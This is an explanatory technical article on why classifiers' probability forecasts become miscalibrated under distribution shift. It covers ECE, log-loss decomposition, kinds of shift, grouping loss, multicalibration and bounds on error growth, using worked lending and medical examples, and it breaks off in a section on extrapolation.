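# Why probability forecasts become miscalibrated when the input distribution moves, and how the error grows

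## What calibration, log-loss and drift mean

A probabilistic classifier takes a description of a case and outputs a probability for each possible outcome, rather than only the most likely one. Banks use such models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and hospitals use them to estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate. An organisation typically fits the model once, on past records, and then applies it to new cases for months or years. The model's probabilities may match the observed frequencies at first, but the match often gets worse when the mix of cases changes or when similar cases start to have different outcomes.

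Suppose a bank uses a model to predict loan defaults. Here x stands for everything the bank records about an applicant (income, job, existing debts), and the outcome is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. The true conditional probability c(x) is the actual frequency of default among applicants with record x, and the prediction f(x) is the probability that the model outputs for them. Nobody observes c(x) directly, because each loan either defaults or doesn't. A single default can't show that a forecast of 20% was wrong, so checking the forecasts requires a large group of loans with similar ones.

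### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, for every probability s that it outputs, a fraction s of the cases with that prediction turn out to have the outcome:

P(outcome = 1 | f(x) = s) = s

The left-hand side, plotted against s, is the reliability curve r(s). For a calibrated model, it is the diagonal. In *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to weather forecasting and reprint a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into bands. The band from 40 to 49% held 15 forecasts, and rain followed 8 of them, or 53%. The curve lies above the diagonal there because the forecasts were too low.

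A lender needs calibrated probabilities because its decision rule depends on them. Suppose a default costs the bank 90 and a good loan earns 10. Lending is then profitable on average when the chance of default is below 10%. If applicants with a predicted 8% chance of default in fact default 12% of the time, the bank will apply the correct rule and still lose money on these loans.

Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds. Suppose half the applicants are salaried and default 2% of the time, and the other half are freelancers and default 18% of the time. A model that outputs 10% for everybody is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the people with that prediction do default. It is wrong about every single applicant. In general r(s) is the average of c(x) over all the cases that share the prediction s, and calibration constrains only that average. (Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020),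 in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use the symbol c(x) for this average, so their formulas need some translation.)

### Expected calibration error

The usual one-number summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability, takes the absolute gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Here are 1,000 invented loans in three bins, with the same prediction for every loan in a bin to keep the arithmetic simple.

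| Prediction | Loans | Defaults | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.043

So the predictions are off by 4.3 percentage points on average. The choice of bins affects the answer. Put all 1,000 loans in one bin and the mean prediction is 0.150 against an observed 0.173, a gap of only 0.023, because the forecasts that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. (Sampling error also distorts ECE, especially in small bins.)

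With more than two classes, researchers usually compute a different quantity, also called ECE. They compare only the probability of the most likely class, called the confidence, with how often that class is correct. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) uses this version in its benchmark of image, text and advertising models. For the loans above, the confidences are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 and the accuracies are 0.92, 0.75 and 0.50, so the ECE is again 0.043.

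The two versions of ECE can give very different values for the same forecasts. Suppose half the cases have a prediction of 0.2 and an actual frequency of 0.3, and the other half have a prediction of 0.8 and an actual frequency of 0.9. Every forecast is 10 points too low, so the binary ECE is 0.10. But the confidence is 0.8 in both halves, and the accuracy is 0.7 in one and 0.9 in the other, which averages to 0.8, so the confidence ECE is zero. The confidence version can therefore miss a general rise in the outcome rate. This matters when comparing medical studies, where the binary version is the natural one, with studies of image classifiers.

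Neither version is a good measure of how useful a model is. The model that predicts 10% for everybody has an ECE of zero. Ovadia et al. and Silva Filho et al. both make this point, and the latter recommend reporting ECE together with a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster gives the true probability.

### Log-loss and its two parts

Log-loss is the most common such score. For one case, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model predicts a 0.2 probability of default, a borrower who repays adds −ln 0.8 = 0.22 nats and one who defaults adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61. A default adds 4.61 if the prediction was 0.01 and infinity if it was exactly zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

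The Brier score is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, (f(x) − y)², where y is 0 or 1. It can't exceed 1 for any case, so it is much less sensitive to confident mistakes. (Brier's original definition sums over both classes and gives twice this number.)

Both scores are proper. If the outcome has frequency r among some group of cases and the model outputs p for all of them, their expected log-loss is

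−r ln p − (1 − r) ln(1 − p)

and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = r. At that point the loss equals the entropy of the outcome, H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r). At any other p the loss is larger, and the excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed frequency to the prediction:

KL(r‖p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

Averaging over all the predictions that the model makes gives

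expected log-loss = average of KL(r(s)‖s) + average of H(r(s))

The first term is the calibration part, which is zero exactly when the model is calibrated. The second term, called refinement, measures how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the prediction is known. The same split holds for the Brier score, with squared distance in place of the divergence (*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, 2024). *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states the split for every proper scoring rule and any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, so we don't need to assume that the data come from a fixed distribution.

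For the 1,000 loans, the total log-loss is 0.414 nats, of which 0.009 is calibration and 0.405 is refinement. Calibration is only about 2% of the total, even though an ECE of 0.043 is large enough to matter to a lender. Its share is small because the divergence grows with the square of the gap, roughly as (r − p)²/(2p(1 − p)) for small gaps. Doubling every gap therefore roughly quadruples the calibration part of log-loss but only doubles the ECE. The same gap also adds more log-loss when the prediction is close to 0 or 1. A gap of five points adds 0.005 nats when the prediction is 0.50 and the frequency is 0.55, but 0.059 nats when the prediction is 0.01 and the frequency is 0.06. The error can therefore grow at different rates under the two measures on the same data.

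Recalibration adjusts the output probabilities with a fitted function, without changing the model, and can remove only the first term. In the example, the ideal function changes 0.05 to 0.08, 0.20 to 0.25 and 0.60 to 0.50, which reduces log-loss from 0.414 to 0.405. Recalibration can't reduce it further, because it gives two loans with the same prediction the same adjusted probability. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration error as the amount by which the best possible recalibration would reduce the loss, and refinement error as the loss that remains.

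Part of the remaining loss still comes from the model. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues with ten cases and three classes, the log-loss of 1.12 splits into a calibration loss of 0.29 and a refinement loss of 0.83. A model with the true probabilities would have a log-loss of 0.64 on the same cases. The refinement loss is 0.19 higher than that because the model gives six of the ten cases the same prediction, although they come from two kinds of input with different true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this component the grouping loss. The lender that predicts 10% for everybody has the same defect. Its log-loss is 0.325, compared with 0.285 for a model that predicts 2% for salaried applicants and 18% for freelancers, although both models are perfectly calibrated.

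Log-loss can therefore rise while the model stays calibrated. Suppose the share of freelancers goes from 50% to 90%. For the better of those two models, the one with f(x) = c(x), the average log-loss rises from 0.285 to 0.434 because repayment is harder to predict for freelancers (the entropy is 0.47 nats, against 0.10 for salaried applicants). Every prediction still equals the true probability of repayment, so neither recalibrating the model nor retraining it on the same inputs would lower the log-loss.

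Log-loss can also fall while calibration gets worse. If the freelancers disappear and salaried applicants begin to default at 5% while the model still predicts 2%, log-loss falls from 0.285 to 0.215. A bank that monitored only log-loss would record an improvement, even though defaults are 2.5 times the predicted rate.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Drift is change over time in the distribution that cases come from. Developers train a model on the source distribution, and users later apply it to the target distribution. A distribution over inputs and outcomes consists of how common each x is and what c(x) is, and the standard terms depend on which of these changes. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) wrote the survey *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* because researchers were using the same names for different things, including "covariate shift" for opposite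 situations. The terminology is still not fully consistent, and *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists further variants, including "virtual drift" for a change in the inputs and "real drift" for a change in the relation.

**Covariate shift** means that the distribution of inputs changes while c(x) stays the same. The influx of freelancers was one example. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a numerical example in which c(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)) throughout and the inputs form two clusters, centred at −2 and 2 in training and at −1 and 1 in use. The inputs in use lie closer to 0, where both outcomes are equally likely, but the probability of the outcome at any given x is unchanged.

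**Label shift** means that the overall frequency of the outcome changes while the distribution of inputs within each outcome stays the same. This assumption suits situations where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the unchanged model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before but is much more common. Lipton's group suspect that the real rate is above 5%, because a model trained on the old rate should underestimate the risk when it is uncertain.

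Label shift generally changes c(x), which is easy to overlook. Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, the chance that a coughing patient has it is 0.9%. When 5% have it, that chance is 32%. Coughing is as common as ever among the sick and among the healthy, and yet the correct prediction for the same input has gone up more than thirtyfold. (With the new rate in hand, a constant added to the log-odds corrects for this.)

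**Concept shift** means that c(x) itself changes. Label shift is usually a special case with a simple structure, as the coughing patients show, and most authors reserve "concept shift" for changes without that structure. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of diagnostic criteria for mental illness. After a revision, the same patient with the same symptoms may get a different label. In the chapter's lending example, the model causes the change. A bank finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts to lend accordingly. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, and the shoes no longer help predict repayment.

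The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* reports that Covid-19 had a negative effect on the models UK banks were using. According to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*, the survey covered 32 banks in August 2020, and more than a third reported this effect. A given job and income plausibly implied a different risk of default during a lockdown, which would be concept shift. But the mix of applicants surely changed too, and a survey about performance can't separate the two.

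That ambiguity is normal. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought in 2012 that simultaneous changes in the inputs and in the relation were rarer than the pure types. Later work disagrees. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, take it as given that real shifts combine both, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in the relation as prevalent in tabular data, because of missing variables and hidden confounders. (In image recognition, where people label the same picture the same way from one year to the next, changes in the inputs are the more common kind.)

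Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on which variables the model is missing. Suppose the bank records income but not savings. At a given income, borrowers with savings default 2% of the time and those without default 12% of the time. If half have savings, c(x) at that income is 7%. If a hard year reduces the share with savings to a fifth, c(x) rises to 10%. The default rate for each combination of income and savings has not changed, so this is pure covariate shift for a bank that records both, but concept shift for a bank that records only income.

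Analysts can divide a rise in average loss between a change in the inputs and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In the simplest version, which *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) takes as its starting point, they first change the inputs while keeping the old relation, then change the relation on the new inputs, and record how much the loss rises at each step. But the old relation is unknown for inputs that never occurred in the source data. Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a shared distribution, concentrated on inputs that are common in both source and target. This divides the rise into three terms: a greater share of familiar but difficult cases, a changed relation on the shared inputs, and poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training. In their opening example, an employment model trained on census data from West Virginia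 is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and any of the three could account for the drop.

This division is easy to confuse with the separate division into calibration and refinement. When freelancers went from 50% to 90% of applicants, the whole rise in log-loss came from the change in inputs, not from miscalibration.

### What training on log-loss guarantees

Most modern classifiers are trained by minimising average log-loss on the training data. At each input x the expected loss is H(c(x)) + KL(c(x)‖f(x)), and only the second term depends on the model. A training procedure that could choose any function and had unlimited data would arrive at f(x) = c(x) wherever the source distribution has cases. Such a model is both calibrated and accurate on the source distribution.

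Real procedures choose from a restricted family of functions, so their predictions may not be calibrated even on the source. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with logistic regression, a model whose log-odds are linear in the input. Half the cases lack the outcome and are spread evenly from −3 to 1, while the other half have it and are spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true c(x) is then 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. Logistic regression can't produce steps, so the curve that minimises log-loss climbs smoothly through the middle region and reaches about 0.8 at its right-hand edge, where the actual frequency is still 0.5. If logistic regression has an intercept and no penalty on its parameters, its mean prediction does equal the overall outcome rate in the training data, so it is calibrated on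 average across all cases.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected log-loss. Large neural networks can represent such functions with a few extra layers, so a well-trained network plausibly has no such improvement left to make. They offer this as an explanation of why many recent networks are well calibrated without adjustment. The argument applies only when the loss is near its minimum on new cases as well as on the training cases. Older image classifiers that fitted small training sets almost perfectly did not meet that condition, and they were overconfident.

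All of these results concern averages over the source distribution, so an error at some input counts in proportion to how common that input was in training. Suppose freelancers are 1% of the training data, and the model outputs 5% for them when the true probability is 18%. The error adds 0.11 nats to the expected log-loss for each freelancer but only 0.001 to the overall average, so removing it would barely change the quantity that training minimises. If freelancers later make up half of all applicants, the same error in the same frozen model adds 0.055 to the average.

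## How calibration fails while the input-outcome relation stays the same

If f(x) = c(x) at every input that occurs in the target distribution, the model is calibrated there, however much the mix of inputs differs from the training data. The reliability curve at s is the average of c(x) over the cases with prediction s. When f = c, all of those cases have c(x) = s, so changing how common each one is doesn't change the average. If a bank's model correctly predicts 2% for salaried applicants and 18% for freelancers, it therefore stays calibrated on any mixture of the two.

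Conversely, if f(x) differs from c(x) at some input, the model is miscalibrated on a target distribution made up only of cases like that one. So a model stays calibrated under every covariate shift over a given set of inputs if and only if f = c on that set. Any other model can stay calibrated under some of those shifts at most. Pampari and Ermon (2020) note in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* that a classifier that had learned the true relation would be calibrated on both source and target, but they think some error is inevitable in practice.

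Calibration on the source is a much weaker property than f = c, and the difference between them determines what a shift can do. Let w(x) be the importance weight, the ratio of the target density to the source density at x, so that w(x) = 3 for an input that has become three times as common. When c(x) stays the same, an average over the target is a weighted average over the source. The target's reliability curve is therefore

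r_T(s) = E_S[w(x) c(x) | f(x) = s] / E_S[w(x) | f(x) = s]

where E_S is an average over the source. Subtracting the source's own curve gives

r_T(s) − r_S(s) = Cov_S(w(x), c(x) | f(x) = s) / E_S[w(x) | f(x) = s]

The curve moves at s only if w and c are correlated among the cases with that prediction, meaning that the cases that become more common have a higher or lower true probability than the others. If w and c are uncorrelated at every s, the curve stays the same, but ECE can still change because more cases may fall where the curve is further from the diagonal.

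### Cases move along a fixed curve

Suppose the input is a single number x, the true probability is c(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the model outputs f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−5x)). The model's log-odds are five times too large, so it is overconfident everywhere except at x = 0. Each prediction corresponds to exactly one x, so shifting the input distribution does not change the reliability curve. When the model predicts 95%, the outcome occurs 64% of the time under both the source distribution and any target distribution.

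If all the training cases lie close to 0, both probabilities are close to 0.5 and the model looks calibrated. If the cases then move away from 0 together, all sharing one value of x at each stage, the ECE is the gap between the two probabilities at that x, and the excess log-loss is the divergence KL(c‖f).

| x | True probability | Prediction | Gap (ECE) | Excess log-loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
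| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.731 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.953 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.9994 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.99995 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.9999997 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

Near x = 0, ECE grows linearly, because the gap is roughly x, while excess log-loss grows quadratically, as roughly 2x². ECE peaks near x = 0.6 and then falls, because the prediction is already close to 1 while the true probability is still rising. Excess log-loss keeps rising until about x = 1.5. Between x = 0.6 and x = 1, the share of cases without the outcome falls only from 35% to 27%, while the log-loss of each such case rises from 3.0 to 5.0 nats. An analyst who tracked only ECE over this range would therefore report an improvement while log-loss got markedly worse.

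Further out, the excess log-loss falls too. At x = 3 the model is still absurdly overconfident in log-odds, but the outcome occurs 95% of the time and there are few cases left in which the overconfidence costs anything. So neither measure has to rise steadily with distance, even in an example with one input, a smooth true probability and a model whose error in log-odds grows in strict proportion to x. (In a real population the inputs are spread out, and the ECE is the average gap over all of them. This smooths the peaks but doesn't rule them out.)

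Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, object that ECE depends on how often a model makes each prediction, which can distort comparisons between models. They propose a measure that compares the distribution of outcomes given the prediction with the prediction itself, and report that it ranks models more consistently under distribution shift. Their approach seems right for choosing between models, but a lender who wants to know how wrong the probabilities are for this month's applicants needs a measure that accounts for how common each prediction is.

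A fixed curve has the practical advantage that a single correction works everywhere. Dividing the log-odds by five makes this model exactly right at every x. An analyst could learn this correction from any data that include the relevant predictions, but data clustered at x = 0 would contain almost no information about the curve at 0.95.

### The curve itself moves

Suppose two groups of equal size both get the prediction 0.3, and the outcome rate is 0.1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The average rate is 0.3, so the model is calibrated at that prediction. If the second group's share then grows, the rate within each group stays the same, but the overall rate rises above 0.3.

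| Share of second group | Observed frequency | Gap (ECE) | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.509 | 0.611 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.072 | 0.601 | 0.696 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.780 |

The gap grows in proportion to the change in the mix, and the calibration loss grows almost fourfold when the gap doubles. The direction of the error depends on which group grows. If the first group made up the whole mix instead, the observed frequency would fall to 0.1 and the forecast of 0.3 would be 0.2 too high. A correction from 0.3 to 0.4, fitted when the second group's share was 75%, would make the forecasts worse if the share went back to 50%.

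The other columns split the total log-loss as *Beyond calibration* does for proper scores in general. Grouping loss is the average divergence between the true probabilities c(x) and their mean among cases with the same prediction. For the Brier score, it is the variance of c(x) among those cases. Irreducible loss is the loss that remains even for a forecaster who knows c(x).

The model had most of the problem from the start. Its total shortfall against the true probabilities, which is calibration loss plus grouping loss, is 0.102 nats before the shift and 0.087 after it. On average, then, the predictions have come slightly closer to the truth. What changed is that the errors in the two groups used to cancel and now they don't, so the shift turned grouping loss into calibration loss. (The rise in total log-loss comes entirely from the irreducible part, because an outcome with a rate of 0.5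 is as hard to predict as any.)

The range of c(x) among cases with the same prediction limits how far the curve can move. *Beyond calibration* gives the example of a cancer-risk model that is calibrated at 0.6, although some patients with that score are certain to have cancer and others have a 20% chance. The observed frequency at that score could range from 20%, if a clinic saw only the lower-risk patients, to 100%, if it saw only those certain to have cancer.

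Pampari and Ermon built a synthetic case in which the curve moves. The source and target inputs are two-dimensional Gaussians with different covariances, and the true probability depends on only one coordinate. They trained a small neural network on the source and recalibrated it there with isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function to the predictions. Among points with predictions between 0.7 and 0.8, 70 to 80% of those from the source were positive, as calibration requires, but nearly 100% of those from the target were. Movement along a fixed curve can't explain such a large difference within one narrow band, so the points in it must have had quite different true probabilities. On the target, the recalibrated network could be even worse calibrated than the original.

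Measuring grouping loss on real data is hard because nobody observes c(x). *Beyond calibration* takes images with the same confidence, uses a decision tree to sort them into regions of the network's internal representation, and compares accuracy between regions. This gives a lower bound because it misses any variation within a region. The paper tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but substantial grouping loss for most of the classifiers on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. After isotonic recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on ImageNet-R as a whole but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. A language model for classifying questions by topic showed grouping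 loss on five topics absent from its training and no evidence of it on the five topics it was trained on.

A model with no measurable grouping loss on its source can still become miscalibrated when the inputs shift. Suppose the group with a rate of 0.5 makes up only 1% of the source, and the other cases with the prediction 0.3 have a rate of 0.298. The grouping loss is then 0.0009 nats, too small for any realistic test to detect. If that group becomes the whole target, the gap is 0.2, as before.

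Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, studied what happens when a mixture narrows to one of its parts. They used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise. Fifteen kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, plus the clean images, make 76 domains. They pooled all the domains and applied temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single fitted number. The reliability curve for the pooled images looked good, but calibration within single domains was much worse. In their main experiments, pooled scaling reduced the average ECE within a domain only from 7.4% to 5.8% for one standard network.

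The effect was larger on a collection of microscope cell images in which each laboratory experiment is a domain. Pooled scaling reduced the average ECE from 26.2% to 9.8%. When Yu's group let the temperature depend on the image, the average ECE fell to 2.9% on the same domains. Most of the error left after pooled scaling therefore came from differences between experiments, which a single temperature couldn't fit and a check on only the pooled data would have missed.

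### Multicalibration as protection against reweighting

The obvious remedy is to demand calibration within groups as well as overall. Multicalibration does this for a whole family H of functions of the input, and requires for every h in H and every prediction s that

E_S[(y − f(x)) h(x) | f(x) = s] = 0

where y is the outcome, 0 or 1. If h is 1 for freelancers and 0 for everybody else, this is calibration among freelancers. If h is 1 for everybody, it is ordinary calibration. The groups may overlap, and h may also take values between 0 and 1 or above 1, in which case it acts as a weighting of the population.

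Multicalibration comes from research on algorithmic fairness, but it matters for covariate shift because an importance weight is itself a function of the input, so it can belong to H. If the weight w is in H, the weighted average of y − f(x) is zero at every prediction, which means f is calibrated on the target. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) attributes this result to *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022). The target doesn't have to be known in advance, as long as H contains its weights. In the two-group example, multicalibration with respect to the groups would require the model to predict 0.1 for one group and 0.5 for the other instead of 0.3 for both, and the model would then stay calibrated under any mixture of the groups. As H grows, fewer models qualify. If H contains every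 function of the input, only f = c qualifies, which is the exact condition again.

The main claim of Kim and colleagues is about estimating the mean outcome in a new population from a single source of data. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes universal adaptability as low bias in this estimate across a broad class of unknown shifts. *HappyMap* (2023) points out that Kim's group needed only multiaccuracy for this, a weaker property that drops the condition on f(x) = s and requires E_S[(y − f(x)) h(x)] = 0.

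Logistic regression without a penalty has this property for each of its own inputs, because its fitting procedure solves those equations. If one input records whether the applicant is a freelancer, the mean prediction is right among freelancers and among salaried applicants, and therefore right on average for any mixture of the two, provided the makeup of each group stays the same. But the forecasts of 5% and of 30% can both be wrong in every such mixture, in opposite directions. These errors may not matter to a bank that needs to know its total losses, but they do matter to one that approves each applicant with a predicted risk below 10%.

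Multicalibration can't be achieved exactly on finite data, so a small error remains on the source. Ye and Li (2026) prove in *Multicalibration Boosting* that if the source error is at most α, the target error is at most α plus a constant times the distance between the true weights and the nearest function in the relevant family. Even when the weights are in the family, the error can grow. If the target consists only of a group that makes up a share q of the source, α becomes α/q. An error of 0.001 on the source can therefore be an error of 0.1 in a group that makes up 1% of it.

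Ye and Li also ran simulations with a numerical outcome instead of a probability. A random forest was often more accurate overall than a linear model but more biased within subgroups. They then corrected both models by boosting, which repeatedly finds a pattern in the remaining errors and removes it. On curved subgroups and reweightings that they hadn't specified in advance, boosting with decision trees helped substantially, but boosting with constants or linear functions helped only a little. When they withheld the variables that defined the groups, even the trees barely reduced the bias. As with the bank that records income but not savings, a model can't be multicalibrated with respect to a variable that nobody recorded.

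The worst-case guarantees are also numerically very weak. Wu and colleagues prove that if a model with m distinct predictions has a squared multicalibration error below γ⁶/(256m²) with respect to a rich enough family, its squared error on any covered target is within 3γ of the best possible. With ten predictions and γ = 0.1, the theorem requires a squared multicalibration error below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ and guarantees an excess squared error of at most 0.3, which is worse than the 0.25 guaranteed by predicting 0.5 for everybody. The theorem shows that the approach works in the limit, but the simulations are better evidence of how well it works in practice.

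### How fast the error can grow

Without multicalibration, one can still ask how much damage a shift of a given size could do. It is tempting to argue that if no input has become more than twice as common, ECE can at most double. The two-group example refutes this, since its ECE goes from 0 to 0.2 while the weights never exceed 2. ECE on the source may be small only because errors cancel, so it can't serve as the starting point. The average individual error |f(x) − c(x)| can, because it never cancels and is always at least as large as the ECE. If the largest weight is U,

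ECE_T ≤ E_S[w(x) |f(x) − c(x)|] ≤ U × E_S|f(x) − c(x)|

The largest weight may belong to a handful of inputs, so it is often better to use the average of the squared weights. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

ECE_T ≤ √(E_S[w(x)²] × E_S[(f(x) − c(x))²])

A third limit does without weights. For a binary outcome, and without bins, ECE is the largest value of E[g(f(x)) (y − f(x))] over all functions g with values between −1 and 1. (The best g is 1 where the reliability curve lies above the diagonal and −1 where it lies below.) For any particular g, the quantity inside the average is between −1 and 1. Its mean can therefore differ between two distributions by at most twice their total variation distance TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. If this holds for every g, it also holds for the maximum:

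|ECE_T − ECE_S| ≤ 2 × TV

TV here is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes, so the limit also applies when c(x) changes. Under pure covariate shift, this distance equals the total variation distance between the input distributions.

In the two-group example, every case has an individual error of 0.2. The weights for the first and second groups are 0.5 and 1.5 when the second group's share is 75%, and 0 and 2 when it is 100%. The last three columns give the largest ECE possible under each limit.

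| Share of second group | Actual ECE | By largest weight | By squared weights | By total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

All three limits are loose. The two that use weights allow an ECE of 0.2 before any shift, because they start from the individual errors. The total variation limit is right when there is no shift but five times too large afterwards, and at 100% it is uninformative because ECE can never exceed 1. The weight limits also require knowing the individual errors, which depend on the unknown c(x) and can't be found from a calibration test on source data.

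A sharper limit follows from the covariance formula at the start of this section. If the model is calibrated on the source, then

ECE_T ≤ √(average variance of w among cases with the same prediction) × √(grouping loss for the Brier score)

In the example this is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for a share of 75% and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 for 100%. Both values equal the actual ECE because, with only two groups, the weights and the true probabilities are perfectly correlated. In a population with many kinds of case, much of the change in the mix will be unrelated to c(x), and the actual ECE will be lower than this product.

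Research papers on calibration under shift mostly apply the squared-weight argument to a loss that can be computed case by case. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, apply it to the difference between source and target loss. This replaces the average squared weight with the variance of the weights, which is zero when nothing has shifted. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *AUGCAL*, who train models on simulated images for use on real ones, keep the average squared weight. Both groups then replace the square root of the product of the two averages with half their sum, which makes it easy to argue for reducing both but loosens the limit further. In the version with the average squared weight, the limit is no longer useful as a number. The weights average 1 over the source, so their average square is at least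 1 and the half-sum is at least 0.5, even for a perfect model with no shift.

Estimating the weights from data adds another source of error. Park and colleagues train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and derive the weights from its output. Their upper bound on the target's calibration error multiplies that classifier's estimation error by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest weight. This factor is 81 when U is 2 and 14,641 when U is 10.

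Both weight limits become uninformative when the target contains inputs that the source doesn't, because the weight there is a positive density divided by zero. If 99% of cases are unchanged and 1% are of a kind that never occurred in training, the largest weight and the average squared weight are both infinite. They reflect the source's lack of information about the model's errors on the new cases. Total variation is more useful here. The distance is about 0.01, so ECE can change by at most 0.02 however bad the predictions for the new cases are. But this limit also becomes uninformative when source and target don't overlap, as with the clusters at x = 0 and x = 1 in the first example. The gap in that example is at most 0.31 at any x, and all three limits are far above that.

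The weights can also become very large when source and target overlap. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and their mean moves by d standard deviations. The ratio of the densities has no maximum, however small d is, so the first limit is infinite. The average squared weight is exp(d²), which is 2.7 for d = 1, 55 for d = 2 and about 8,100 for d = 3. For a model with a root-mean-square individual error of 0.05 on the source, the second limit is 0.08 for d = 1, 0.37 for d = 2 and 4.5 for d = 3. The last value is meaningless as a guarantee because a probability can't be off by more than 1, although the actual error may hardly have changed.

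There is one common kind of drift for which much more can be said. Suppose a new population gradually replaces part of the old one, as when a bank starts to take applicants from a comparison website and their share t goes up month by month, with both populations otherwise unchanged. For each g, the average in the definition of ECE is then a mixture of its values in the two populations, so

ECE(t) ≤ (1 − t) × ECE_old + t × ECE_new

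The same reasoning applies between any two values of t, so ECE is a convex function of the share. If the model was calibrated on the old population, ECE starts at its minimum of zero. It therefore never falls as the share grows, and it is always at most t times its final value. The calibration part of log-loss is also convex in t. In the two-group example, it has reached only about a quarter of its final value halfway through the change.

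This is consistent with the sigmoid example, because the cases there moved together from 0 through 0.6 to 1, and a population at 0.6 is not a mixture of populations at 0 and 1. The error also may not grow steadily if the model was miscalibrated to begin with, since errors on the new cases may at first offset errors on the old ones. Suppose a model is 0.05 too high for the old population and 0.05 too low for the new one at the same predictions. As the new population's share grows, the model's ECE falls to zero when the shares are equal and then rises back to 0.05.

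## What models predict where training data are sparse or absent

Importance weights give no useful limit on the error at inputs that never occurred in training, because the weight there is infinite. The prediction at such an input depends mostly on the kind of model. That prediction has no direct effect on the training loss, so many functions can fit the data equally well and still disagree there. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the general point that for any finite window of training inputs, infinitely many processes agree inside the window to within any tolerance and differ arbitrarily outside it. Collecting more cases from the same window doesn't settle which process is right.

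Suppose a factory uses a sensor reading x to predict whether a part is faulty. The training readings are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the true log-odds of a fault are 5x. The probability of a fault therefore rises from 0.7% to 99.3% across that range, and half of all parts are faulty. Readings above 1.5 occur only when the sensor is broken. They carry no information about the part, so c(x) there equals the overall fault rate, 0.5. A model cannot learn this from the training data, which contain no readings above 1.

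### Straight lines and flat leaves

Given enough data, logistic regression fits the log-odds with the line 5x, so f(x) = c(x) at every training input. Above x = 1, the model's log-odds continue along the same line.

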